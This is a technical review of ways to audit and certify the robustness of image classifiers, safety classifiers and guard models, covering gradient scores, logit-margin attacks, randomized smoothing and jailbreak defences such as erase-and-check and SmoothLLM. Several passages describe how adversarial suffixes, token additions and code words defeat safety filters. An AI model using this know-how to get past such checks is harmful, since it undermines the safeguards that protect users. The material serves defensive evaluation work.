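Gradient length clearly separates ordinary image networks from networks trained on adversarial examples. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) compared three pairs of ImageNet classifiers, each with one network of each kind. They measured gradient length on 10,000 images as the sum of the absolute derivatives of the loss. They then attacked the networks with PGD (ten steps) and AutoAttack, which could each change a pixel by up to 4/255 of its range.

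| Network | Training | Average gradient norm | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 3,013 | 0.25% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 57 | 39.98% | 34.96% |
| Swin-B | Ordinary | 3,892 | 2.77% | 0.00% |
| Swin-B | Adversarial | 37 | 59.25% | 56.16% |
| Swin-L | Ordinary | 2,408 | 2.07% | 0.00% |
| Swin-L | Adversarial | 34 | 61.33% | 59.56% |

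Any cut-off between 57 and 2,408 sorts the six networks correctly, but this is an easy case because the gradients within each pair differ by a factor of roughly 50 to 100.

The team also tested whether small gradients cause robustness. They trained a Swin transformer (an image network built on attention layers) on unaltered images only, with a penalty on the length of the loss gradient. Under AutoAttack it classified 51.6% of images correctly, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training and 0.0% for ordinary training. When the limit on changes to each image was a quarter as large, the penalty gave 72.0% and adversarial training 72.5%. The penalty probably produced real robustness and not just masked gradients, because AutoAttack doesn't rely on gradients alone and the network's accuracy fell towards zero as the limit was raised.

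The penalty worked only with smooth activation functions. On a ResNet-50 with GELU units, whose slope changes gradually, accuracy under AutoAttack reached 30.0%, close to the 32.6% that adversarial training achieved. With ReLU units it reached only 6.8%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell to 16.9%. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute this to jumps in the ReLU network's gradient, which can prevent training from reducing the penalty.

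These results support the auditor's premise less than they may seem to. A penalty applied throughout training reduces gradients across the whole training set, and in a smooth network this leaves few steep regions near the data. An auditor who finds a small gradient at one input of a finished classifier doesn't know whether gradients are also small at nearby inputs.

On the ordinary ResNet-50, tiny gradients marked images where a gradient-following attack got stuck, even though the images could be flipped. PGD failed on 0.25% of the images, about 25 of them, and the gradient on those averaged 0.030, a hundred-thousandth of the network's overall average. AutoAttack flipped them all. The likely cause of the tiny gradients is saturation, because they were gradients of the cross-entropy loss.

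Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also report that gradients within one network are much smaller on images where PGD fails than on images where it succeeds. For the robust ResNet-50, the averages were 11.8 and 86.8. But these figures fit the overall average only if the second group includes images that the network misclassified before any attack. Such images make up about three fifths of that group, and they tend to have large loss gradients anyway, so the comparison partly measures the error rate.

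Gradient length was also a poor guide when two networks were close in robustness. The adversarially trained Swin transformer had a slightly larger average gradient than the most robust penalised one, but it was more robust, with 56.1% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with 52.5%.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, tested how well several scores rank larger groups of models by robustness. They computed each score for 38 vision models, using ten photographs of faces or places unrelated to the models' task. They compared each score's ranking with one based on accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack. Pairwise agreement is the share of model pairs that the score and the attack put in the same order, so guessing gives 0.5.

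Two of the scores are the first-order radius and CLEVER. The team's own score, structural gradient alignment (SGA), ignores the gradient's length. It keeps only the signs of the derivatives, draws them as an image and measures how well the edges in that image coincide with the edges in the photograph. The idea is that robust networks react to the outlines of objects, while fragile ones react to scattered pixels. To test it, the team also computed SGA after shuffling the positions of the derivatives. The table averages the agreement over the two sets of photographs:

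| Models compared | Number | First-order radius | CLEVER | SGA | SGA, positions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, ℓ2 attack | 13 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Image classifiers, ℓ∞ attack | 14 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Vision-language classifiers, ℓ∞ attack | 7 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Vision-language models that write answers, ℓ∞ attack | 5 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

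For classifiers, the first-order radius put between 75% and 88% of pairs of models in the right order of robustness. That is accurate enough to decide which model to attack first, but not to approve a model. For models that write their answers, the first-order radius did only slightly better than guessing, and CLEVER did worse. The figures in the last row are the least certain because they come from only five models, which make ten pairs.

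SGA did best in every group, and much of its advantage came from measuring where in the picture the network was sensitive. A prompt has no edges to compare with a gradient, so an auditor can't apply this score to text without adapting it.

SGA also has 4,608 possible settings. The version in the table uses the setting that spreads the models' scores furthest apart. When the team instead used the correct ranking to choose settings, agreement rose to 0.98, but some of that gain must come from having so many settings to try. PGD ranked one vision-language classifier as the most robust of seven, but SGA usually ranked it fifth. Wang and colleagues present SGA as a first screen before full attacks. They don't claim that scores are comparable between groups, and an auditor with a single classifier has no group to rank it in.

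A gradient whose direction hardly changes suggests a smooth classifier, but not necessarily a robust one. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained three copies of a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. One was trained normally, one on adversarial examples of size 0.1 and one on adversarial examples of size 0.2. At the first step of an attack, the average cosine between successive gradients was 0.76 for the network trained at size 0.1 and 0.20 for the network trained at size 0.2, yet the network trained at size 0.2 was more robust.

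*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) also measures how much the gradient's direction varies, and treats high variation as an obstacle to attacks. Gradient attacks can fail because the gradients are masked or because the model is robust, and an auditor can't tell which from high variation alone.

### Stable outputs and stable decisions

A gradient score leaves out the margin between the output and the decision threshold, which determines how much the output can change before the decision does. With a threshold of 0.99, an input at p = 0.9933 loses its flag once p falls by slightly more than 0.003, even though most auditors would call an output stable if it changed that little.

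Hu and colleagues' first-order estimate predicted failures on reworded questions less well than the original margin alone (0.683 against 0.869). The estimate was the predicted loss of margin divided by the margin, so adding gradient information to the margin made the prediction worse.

Their best predictor used three quantities: the margin, the size of the shift in activations at a late layer, and how much that shift grew over the next few layers. It scored 0.953 for Qwen3-32B and 0.910 for Gemma 4 31B on questions and types of rewrite held out from fitting. They had chosen the layers using the same data, so these scores may be somewhat too high. For Qwen3-32B, measuring the growth means running the rewritten question through 54 of the model's 64 layers. Finishing the run to see whether the answer changes takes little more compute, so the predictor is more useful for explaining failures than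 for avoiding tests.

The size of the shift is also not enough to predict whether the answer will change, because two shifts of equal length can move the same logit in opposite directions. When the team changed the direction of a shift in Qwen3-32B but kept its length and growth the same, the answer could change.

Du and Ma (2026), in *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, studied language models that generate continuous vectors and then decode them into tokens. They proved the usual kind of bound, margin divided by worst-case sensitivity, and then tested a practical first-order score. Some decisions flipped inside the radius the score implied, so Du and Ma treat the score as a diagnostic, not a certificate. They also warn that a larger margin doesn't show that one model has a wider decision region than another, because the margin is measured in logits and grows when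 the logits are scaled up.

A classifier's decision can stay the same under small input changes and still be wrong. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* examines a score based on six mild changes to an image: slight rotation, brightening, added noise, higher contrast, blur and JPEG compression. The score combines how often the label stays the same with how much the confidence changes. Four networks classifying retinal scans kept their label under 91% to 93% of the changes, but were right on only 62% to 65% of the scans. A safety classifier could similarly keep labelling a harmful prompt as safe when the prompt is slightly changed.

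The paper's main question is whether this kind of consistency reveals errors that confidence alone would not. Whether a label flips depends on how far the logits move and on the margin, which the original output already contains. Consistency can therefore add something only if the logits of wrong predictions move differently from those of right predictions with the same original output. On ordinary images, the size of the movement barely separated wrong from right predictions with similar margins, scoring 0.515, where 0.5 is guessing. For 16 combinations of network and dataset, the consistency score detected errors less well than confidence did (0.819 against 0.876) and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

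The result reversed under a PGD attack limited to 2/255 per pixel. Consistency separated clean from attacked images with a score of 0.83, while confidence scored 0.37, worse than guessing, because the attack tended to produce confident mistakes. An attacker who knew about the check could evade it by also making the wrong answer stable, although far fewer of those attacks succeeded. An auditor who runs stability tests only on ordinary prompts therefore misses the inputs where the tests add the most.

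### Which changes count as nearby

A gradient test describes small changes, and robustness to small changes may not extend to slightly larger ones. Durgule's networks show how sharp the difference can be:

| Training | No attack | Attack of size 0.1 | Attack of size 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial examples of size 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial examples of size 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

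Durgule recorded the loss during attacks of size 0.1 and found nearly identical curves for the two adversarially trained networks, with final losses of 0.388 and 0.440. Because the networks differ by 60 percentage points at size 0.2, the paper concludes that loss curves don't reliably distinguish levels of robustness. But the two networks are almost equally robust at size 0.1, so the similar curves were accurate for that size and only failed to predict the gap at size 0.2. This result comes from one small architecture on one dataset, but a gradient measured at the original input is even more local than a curve recorded along an attack.

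How far a change moves an input is also a poor guide to how often it flips predictions, so an auditor who ranks changes by distance can misjudge which matter most. In the experiments on mild changes to images, brightening moved CIFAR-10 images about twice as far as JPEG compression did, but it flipped 2.8% of predictions, compared with 21.7% for compression.

For text, whether a rewording causes a failure can depend on the rest of the prompt. Hu and colleagues took questions from ReClor, a reading test, and presented each one with its four answer options in four different orders. Of the 32 rewordings that turned a right answer into a wrong one in at least one order, 28 did so in only one order and none did so in all four. A test that uses only one order can therefore miss failures that appear in another, even though the order doesn't affect which answer is correct.

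Changes elsewhere in a text can also affect a decision that an auditor has tested in isolation. When Du and Ma held the vectors at eight positions fixed and altered the others, 1.1% to 2.4% of the token choices at the fixed positions changed, depending on the model. If an auditor computes a radius for one position while holding the others constant, the radius doesn't cover changes at those other positions.

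The inputs that defeat safety classifiers are often further away still. Even a perfect measurement of the robust radius in embedding space would not have covered the code puzzles and code words that red-teamers used to get past Anthropic's earlier classifiers.

### Curvature of a different kind

Some papers report that curvature predicts robustness but don't mean the Hessian. Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, measure the curvature of a graph. They take a network's embeddings of many images, link each image to its nearest neighbours in the same class, and compare the neighbourhoods of linked images. The Ollivier–Ricci curvature of a link is

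κ = 1 − W/d

where d is the distance between the two images in the graph and W is the average distance needed to carry one neighbourhood onto the other. Curvature is high when the neighbourhoods largely overlap. The calculation involves no derivatives of the classifier. The favourable direction is also reversed, since robust networks tend to have low Hessian curvature but high graph curvature.

The graph measure also predicts something different, which is accuracy on images that no attacker chose. Hazratian and Zia saved a ResNet-18 repeatedly during training on CIFAR-10 and measured each saved version's accuracy on shifted data, such as newly collected or corrupted photographs. Graph curvature had a rank correlation of 0.68 with that accuracy. Two simpler quantities, the average length of the embeddings (−0.91) and how much they crowd into a few directions (0.93), correlated more strongly.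 If the reported p-values come from the standard test, the curvature correlation is based on about 20 saved versions and the embedding-length correlation on about 40, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

The correlations disappeared or reversed when the team shuffled labels or rewired the graph. This is good evidence that the measure depends on how the network groups the classes, but weaker evidence that it predicts robustness. Accuracy on shifted data usually rises during training, and any quantity that changes steadily over the same period will correlate with it. Hazratian and Zia recommend their combined score only for comparing versions from one training run. If the result holds for text, an operator could use the score to choose which version of a guard model to release, but not to compare two vendors' models.

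*Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2023) uses "curvature" in yet another sense, to mean how much the path of successive video frames bends in a network's representations. Adversarial training greatly reduced this curvature in a ResNet-50, but training the network to tolerate shifted images reduced it only slightly, so it doesn't track robustness in general.

### Guard models and activation probes

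No published study appears to have compared gradient or curvature scores with measured robustness for guard models or activation probes. How well the other results apply to these classifiers depends on the type of classifier.

For a linear probe, the first-order radius is the exact distance to the decision boundary in activation space, so the image experiments add nothing to our knowledge of its accuracy there. The open question is whether any text can change the activations in a way that flips the decision.

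Guard models are deep networks, so the image results are more relevant to them, but those results may not fully apply for two reasons. First, the clearest result, the gap between ordinary and adversarially trained networks, helps only if the guard models being compared differ in the same way. If none of them was trained to withstand changes to its embeddings, their gradients may all be large, and the auditor would have to use the scores for finer distinctions, where they were less accurate. Second, an attacker can change pixels by almost any small amount, whereas someone typing a prompt can only change whole tokens.

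The results for vision-language models that write answers are weak evidence for or against using these measures on guard models. The attacks on the vision-language models altered pictures, and CLEVER and the first-order radius did badly partly because an open-ended answer lacks the obvious margin that a guard model with two verdict tokens has.

Hu and colleagues' experiments come closest to an audit of a guard model. Their models chose between the tokens A, B, C and D, much as a guard model chooses between "safe" and "unsafe", and the changes were rewordings that people might actually type. The margin between a guard model's verdict tokens is therefore probably a better guide to flips than a first-order estimate. This is an extrapolation, because a verdict on harm may depend on particular words more than an answer to an exam question does. Auditors can check it with paraphrase tests on the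 guard model itself.

### Why a failure is worth more than a pass

If the logit gradient at a flagged prompt has a norm g that is large relative to the margin m, moving the embeddings slightly further than m/g against the gradient should clear the flag. The auditor can check this with one more forward pass. If the decision flips, the robust radius at that input is no larger than the distance moved, regardless of masking or curvature. The auditor can then look for real token swaps in the same direction and run the classifier on those too.

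The first-order radius can be wrong. For the probe that takes the maximum over 100 nearly equal token scores, it was a tenth of the true radius, so a step of that length would not have flipped the decision. Checking the decision after the step would have revealed the error.

An auditor can't conclude from a small gradient alone that a classifier is robust. The gradient may also be small because of a saturated probability or a rounding step, or the slope may be steep a short distance away. To rule these out, the auditor has to attack the classifier or prove a bound, which is the work the gradient test was meant to avoid.

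How much a pass should change an auditor's mind depends on how often fragile classifiers pass. The following numbers are invented. Before the test, the auditor thinks the classifier is equally likely to be robust or fragile, and robust classifiers pass 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a classifier is robust after a pass is

(0.5 × 0.9)/(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × f)

where f is the share of fragile classifiers that pass.

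| | f = 60% | f = 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "robust" before the test | 50% | 50% |
| After a pass | 60% | 49% |
| After a failure | 20% | 67% |

If 60% of fragile classifiers pass, a pass is weak evidence of robustness. If 95% pass, a pass is very slight evidence of fragility and a failure is evidence of robustness, because fragile classifiers then pass more often than robust ones. This can happen when the auditor differentiates the probability, since saturation lets fragile classifiers pass while robust ones with modest logits fail.

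Checking each failure ensures that a failure is never evidence of robustness. Suppose a classifier is "robust" if no input change within a set distance flips its decision, and the auditor counts a failure only after finding such a change. A robust classifier then always passes, so a failure lowers the probability of robustness to zero. From a starting probability of 50%, a pass raises it to 62.5% if 60% of non-robust classifiers also pass, but only to 51% if 95% do.

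Estimating f, the share of fragile classifiers that pass the gradient test, requires experiments on the kind of classifier being audited. In Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' comparison, all three fragile networks would have failed the test with a suitable cut-off, so f would have been zero, but results from three image networks can't establish f for guard models. An auditor could estimate it by running the gradient test on guard models that attackers have already broken and counting how many pass.

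## Tests based on logit margins, sampling and proofs

An auditor can measure the distance to a label change without using the slope of p. Some methods follow the gradient of the logit margin until the label changes. Others count how often the label changes under random noise, or prove that no perturbation below a certain size can change it. Most of these methods need far more computation than a single gradient.

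### Searching on the logit margin

Each step of PGD, the multi-step gradient attack, is meant to increase an objective, usually the cross-entropy loss. This loss saturates along with p. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a CIFAR-10 network for which almost every coordinate of the loss gradient was zero. PGD was ineffective until they divided the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the network's decisions.

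A margin objective avoids this. For an input whose correct class is y, the version that Carlini and Wagner used is the largest of the other logits minus z_y. It is positive exactly when the classifier picks a wrong class, and it keeps its slope when p is close to 1. It still grows with the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein note that extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. They proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

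DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit)/(z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ is the largest logit and z₍₃₎ is the third largest. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant, or adding the same constant to each, does not change the ratio.

Across 43 image classifiers, average robust accuracy under Croce and Hein's improved version of PGD was 54.0% with the cross-entropy objective, 49.5% with the margin and 48.5% with DLR. Searching on cross-entropy therefore missed flips on about one image in twenty that searching on the other objectives revealed. AutoAttack combines a cross-entropy search, a DLR search and two older attacks, one of which uses no gradients. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the designers had reported for all but two of more than 50 classifiers. It is still a standard test for image classifiers, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues relied on it in 2024.

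DLR doesn't work for a safety classifier with two labels because its denominator needs a third logit. If an auditor substitutes the second-largest logit, the numerator and denominator cancel, and DLR equals −1 for every correctly classified input. The gradient is then zero and the search never moves, so the test itself has masked the gradient. Qwen3Guard has three labels, which is enough for plain DLR but not for the version in AutoAttack, which aims at a chosen wrong class and also uses the fourth-largest logit.

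For a two-label classifier, the auditor can search directly on the logit margin, z − log(t/(1 − t)). In Qwen3Guard's strict mode, when the verdict is the most likely label, the margin is the larger of the "unsafe" and "controversial" logits minus the "safe" logit.

Multiplying the logits by a positive constant changes this margin but hardly affects the search. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient under an ℓ∞ limit, and normally only its direction under an ℓ2 limit, so the constant cancels unless it makes the numbers overflow or round to zero. The auditor can prevent that by dividing all margins by one fixed number, such as the standard deviation of the logits on a test set.

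A margin search requires the weights. Like any attack, it gives only an upper bound on the robust radius. Rounding steps and saturated hidden units can still block it.

### When a large margin guarantees the decision

If no logit can move by more than e, a margin above 2e guarantees that the decision won't change. The leading logit falls by at most e and the runner-up rises by at most e, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2e. *FragileFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact in a method for making models more robust during fine-tuning. For a classifier with a single logit and a fixed threshold, only the logit can move, so a margin above e is enough.

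This holds for every classifier, however fragile, so the auditor must find e to learn anything about a particular one. Suppose a guard model gives "harmful" a log-likelihood of −0.05 and "harmless" −3.05, for a margin of 3. If a rewording can change each log-likelihood by at most 1, the verdict can't flip. If it can change each by 2, the verdict may flip despite having the same margin.

Margins alone can also mislead an auditor who compares classifiers. In the earlier saturation example, classifier A has twelve times B's margin but a smaller radius.

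A Lipschitz constant can supply a valid e. However, *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) notes that computing this constant exactly is NP-hard for an unrestricted deep network. The upper bounds that researchers can compute for such a network are typically very large, so the distance they guarantee is tiny.

Testing can't establish a bound on how far the logits can move. If an auditor rewords a prompt 50 times and no logit moves by more than 1, the next rewording may still move a logit by 4.

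*FragileFlow* also assumes a limit on how far the logits move, but for changes to the model's trainable parameters, not to the input. This assumption may fail with a small probability, which Li and colleagues add to their final risk bound. They set the required margin to a quantile of the margins on held-out perturbed examples, which identifies the predictions closest to a flip but doesn't limit how far the logits can move.

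### Estimating a radius from labels alone

An auditor who sees only labels can add noise to an input and search for the amount at which the label starts to change. Du, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Label Forensics*, do this as one step in working out what the labels of an undocumented text classifier mean. Their procedure for one sentence is:

1. Convert the sentence into embeddings with the encoder of a separate paraphrasing model.
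2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation α to the embeddings.
3. Decode the result into a new sentence and ask the classifier for its label.
4. Repeat for a batch of noise samples. If at least 70% of the new sentences get the original label, try a larger α, and otherwise a smaller one.
5. Keep halving the interval between the largest α that passed and the smallest that failed until it is no wider than 0.001.

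Every query is an actual sentence, so the method avoids testing embeddings that correspond to no text. But α measures distance in the paraphraser's embedding space, not the classifier's, so an auditor can use α to compare classifiers only if the same paraphraser is used for all of them.

The resulting α isn't a robust radius or a lower bound on one, because up to 30% of the sampled sentences may have changed label. Random sampling is also weak evidence about the worst case, since an attacker needs only one sentence whose label changes.

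Chance can also inflate the estimate. Suppose the auditor draws 20 samples at each step and the true match rate at some α is 60%. There is a 25% chance that at least 14 samples match and the step passes. The search then moves to larger values of α and never retests this one, so the error is not corrected. Using a lower confidence bound instead of the observed match rate would reduce this risk.

The published code also compares each label with the label of the sentence decoded without noise, not with that of the original. If paraphrasing alone turns a flagged prompt into one that the classifier labels harmless, the search measures the stability of the "harmless" label. An auditor should first check that the original and the sentence decoded without noise get the same label.

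Du and colleagues tested five classifiers, including a small jailbreak detector based on DistilBERT. For each label, they sampled 100 sentences from the region that their method had assigned to it. The detector gave the expected label to all 100 sentences from the "clean" region but to only 84 from the "jailbreak" region. With 100 samples, the true rate for the jailbreak region could plausibly be between 76% and 90%. The method tends to select seed sentences with a larger α than typical prompts have, so ordinary jailbreak prompts may be less stable.

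### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing also counts labels under noise, but turns the count into a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and build a second one, the smoothed classifier g. To classify x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate and returns the label that f is most likely to give. If that label has a probability of at least p_A, and p_A is above 1/2, then g gives the same label everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of

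R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(0.975), for example, is about 1.96, because a standard normal variable is below 1.96 with a probability of 97.5%.

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues show that the least robust f consistent with p_A is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the attacker's change. When the attacker moves x by a distance r, the original label's probability under this classifier falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), which stays above 1/2 as long as r is less than R. Any other f with the same p_A gives the original label at least this probability. The proof doesn't depend on how f works internally, so saturation, rounding steps and routing thresholds can't invalidate it.

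For a neural network, the auditor has to estimate p_A by sampling. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the most likely label and another 100,000 to compute a lower confidence bound on its probability. If the bound is 1/2 or less, they issue no certificate.

Suppose an auditor sets σ = 0.5 and f labels all of 1,000 noisy copies of a prompt "harmful". The auditor can then claim with 99.9% confidence that p_A is at least 0.001^(1/1000), or about 0.9931, because if p_A were lower, all 1,000 copies would get that label less than one time in a thousand. Φ⁻¹(0.9931) is about 2.46, so R is about 0.5 × 2.46, or 1.23.

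No result from 1,000 samples could give a larger radius at this noise level. Even if f labels every possible input "harmful", so that the true radius is infinite, the number of samples limits what the auditor can certify:

| Samples, all with the same label | Certified radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.17 |

Disagreement reduces the radius further. If 10 of the 1,000 copies get the other label, R falls to about 0.99.

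More noise would raise the limit, but f has to classify the noisy copies correctly. For a 100-token prompt with 409,600 coordinates, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 320, roughly 260 times the certified radius. A guard model not trained on such noise may give every noisy input the same label. If that label is "harmful", every harmful prompt gets the largest possible certificate, but g also flags every harmless prompt. An auditor should therefore report g's false-alarm rate alongside its certified radii.

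Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images for this reason, but the classifiers still lost accuracy. On ImageNet, they certified 49% of images as correctly classified within a radius of 0.5, using a classifier with 67% accuracy on unaltered images. At a radius of 3, they certified 12%, using a noisier classifier with 44% accuracy. Certifying each image took 110 seconds.

The formula also assumes that g decides by majority, but a safety operator might want a different cut-off to control false alarms. Levine and colleagues cite the result that Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. So if g flags an input when more than a fraction τ of the votes are "harmful", the radius is σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). With τ = 0.9, the 1,000 agreeing samples certify a radius of 0.59 instead of 1.23.

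Levine and colleagues also derived the largest radius provable from the smoothed probability and the length of its gradient. If the auditor knew that the gradient was exactly zero, the radius in the example would rise from 1.23 to just under 1.35. A zero gradient rules out a single region of flips on one side of x, but not two regions on opposite sides, each with half the probability. The gain is larger for less certain votes. At p_A = 0.6, the radius rises from 0.13 to just under 0.42. However, the number of samples that Levine and colleagues needed to estimate the gradient's length grew in proportion to the number of input coordinates.

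### Why the certificate doesn't cover the deployed classifier

The certificate applies to g, but the operator probably runs f, once, on the unaltered prompt. Suppose f flags every input except those within 0.001 of a point that is 0.01 away from x. Random noise has almost no chance of landing in such a small region, so f flags all 1,000 noisy copies and the auditor certifies a radius of 1.23 for g. An attacker can still flip f's decision by moving the input 0.01.

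To benefit from the certificate, the operator has to deploy g and classify many noisy copies of every prompt. Voting takes fewer copies than certifying. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, but the vote was too close to decide the class for 12% of images. They warn that an attacker could often cause such close votes with changes slightly smaller than R. Letting undecided prompts through would therefore leave the system open to attack inside its certified radius, and blocking them would raise its false-alarm rate.

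Linear probes are an exception, because f and g make identical decisions. An auditor who has the weights can compute the distance to the boundary directly, without sampling. The formula gives the same distance when p_A is exact, but estimating p_A from samples gives a smaller radius. For the earlier probe, whose true radius is 6.8, 1,000 samples at σ = 0.5 can certify a radius of at most 1.23. At σ = 5, about 913 of the 1,000 copies would keep their label, and the auditor could certify about 5.9.

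### Erasing tokens from a prompt

Since a certified radius in embedding space may cover no text except the original, some certificates count changed or added tokens instead.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposes a procedure called erase-and-check, which works with any safety classifier, called the filter. It erases up to d tokens from a prompt in every permitted way, runs the filter on the original prompt and each shortened version, and flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

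To prove the guarantee, suppose the filter flags a harmful prompt P and an attacker adds up to d tokens to it. One of the shortened versions has exactly the added tokens removed, so it is P, which the filter flags. The certified detection rate is therefore at least the filter's detection rate on harmful prompts without an attack. Kumar and colleagues measured the rate without an attack at 92% for Llama 2, prompted to act as a filter, and 100% for a fine-tuned DistilBERT, using harmful requests from the AdvBench collection.

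The filter itself doesn't have to be robust, because the certificate comes entirely from the wrapper. When Kumar and colleagues attacked the DistilBERT filter directly, adding 12 tokens was enough to reduce its detection rate to zero. A gradient test on that filter would give no information about the certificate.

The amount of computation depends on where the attacker may add tokens. The table counts the versions to check when the received prompt has 20 tokens and the attacker may have added up to six of them:

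| Where the added tokens may be | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 7 |
| In one block anywhere | 106 |
| Anywhere, separately | 60,460 |

With the small DistilBERT filter on one A100 graphics processor, checking a prompt for a block of up to 30 tokens took 0.30 seconds. Checking for up to two separate tokens took 0.32 seconds, and checking for up to six took 28 seconds.

Checking many versions also creates more chances for a false alarm. With d = 20 and tokens added at the end, the procedure wrongly flagged 3% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 2% with DistilBERT. Those rates are far above the 0.1% of ordinary conversations that Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds to refuse. Kumar and colleagues tested DistilBERT on only 120 safe prompts, too few to measure a rate as low as 0.1%.

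The guarantee holds only if the text contains the whole original harmful prompt. It does not cover an attacker who replaces a word, paraphrases the request, uses code words or adds more than d tokens. It also applies only to harmful prompts that the filter catches when nothing has been added to them.

Kumar and colleagues offer faster variants that have no guarantee. One checks a random 30% of a prompt's shortened versions, and it caught more than 90% of attacked prompts in under 0.03 seconds each. But the team optimised the attacks against the filter alone, so an attacker who targets the variant might do better.

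### Replacing and masking tokens

Smoothing can also use random changes to tokens as noise, which makes it possible to certify against substitutions. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) certify safety detectors this way in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*. They use one kind of noise that replaces tokens with random ones from the vocabulary and another that masks them. The smoothed score is the probability that the detector flags a noisy copy of the input.

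Chen and colleagues solve a knapsack problem to find how far an attacker could lower this score with d substitutions. Each possible noisy text has one probability if the noise starts from the original prompt and another if it starts from the attacker's version. The worst detector consistent with the observed score flags the texts with the highest ratio of the first probability to the second. Adding texts in that order until they account for the observed score gives the lowest score the attacker could reach. If that score is still above the threshold, the decision is certified for d substitutions.

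On AdvBench, a smoothed detector based on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens. One based on Llama-3-8B averaged 6.41 tokens, but only against changes within a padded region at the end of the prompt. Auditors need only the detector's labels to run this procedure. As with Gaussian noise, the certificate applies to the smoothed detector, not to a single run of the original.

A certified radius of two tokens is small compared with the 20-token suffixes that attackers commonly use. Testing with attacks alone would have made the randomised defences look much more robust. Under Chen and colleagues' strongest attack with 20-token suffixes, Llama-3-8B still refused 64% to 82% of harmful requests with three randomised defences, but none with the deterministic ones. They argue that the true robustness of the randomised defences must be low, because 20 tokens are enough to recast a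 harmful request as a harmless one, and that the randomness only hinders the attacker's search.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, use masking alone. Their method keeps the system prompt and chat template intact, on the assumption that the attacker can't change them. Of the N tokens in the user's text, it keeps a random k and hides the rest. A model fine-tuned on such gaps classifies many masked copies, and the majority decides. If the attacker has replaced R tokens, the probability that a copy contains none of them is

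P = C(N − R, k)/C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from N. The derivation counts changed positions, so it covers substitutions but not insertions, which shift every later token.

Cheng and colleagues' condition for a certificate appears to contain an error. They certify R substitutions if p_A − p_B > 1 − 2P, where p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the leading label and the other label. But the attacker can influence every copy that contains a replaced token, which is a fraction 1 − P of the copies. The leading label may lose that fraction of the votes and the other label may gain it, so the usual argument requires p_A − p_B > 2(1 − P).

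With N = 20, k = 5 and 99% of the votes for "harmful", the published condition certifies ten substitutions, half of the user's text, while the stricter condition certifies two. With ten tokens replaced, more than 98% of the copies contain at least one replaced token, so the attacker could change nearly every vote.

Cheng and colleagues' attack results don't depend on the certificate. On Llama-3, their defence reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. It kept 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless requests, while a defence that alters characters kept 74.3%. Given Chen and colleagues' findings, part of the fall in attack success may come from randomness hindering the attacker.

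### The probabilistic certificate for SmoothLLM

SmoothLLM protects a chat model by making N copies of a prompt, randomly changing a fixed percentage of the characters in each and generating a reply to each copy. A judge then labels every reply as jailbroken or not, and the user receives a reply that matches the majority label. An operator could use the same kind of vote with a guard model.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out the original certificate, which assumes that the attacker's suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the attack fails whenever at least k characters of the suffix are changed. The probability that one altered copy defeats the attack follows from counting how many changes land in the suffix, and the probability that at least half of the copies defeat it follows from the binomial distribution.

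Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two chat models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Vicuna. Attack success fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed, but didn't reach zero. They therefore allow the attack to survive with a probability of at most ε after k or more changes. The probability a that one copy defeats the attack is then at least

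a ≥ (1 − ε) × (probability that at least k changes land in the suffix)

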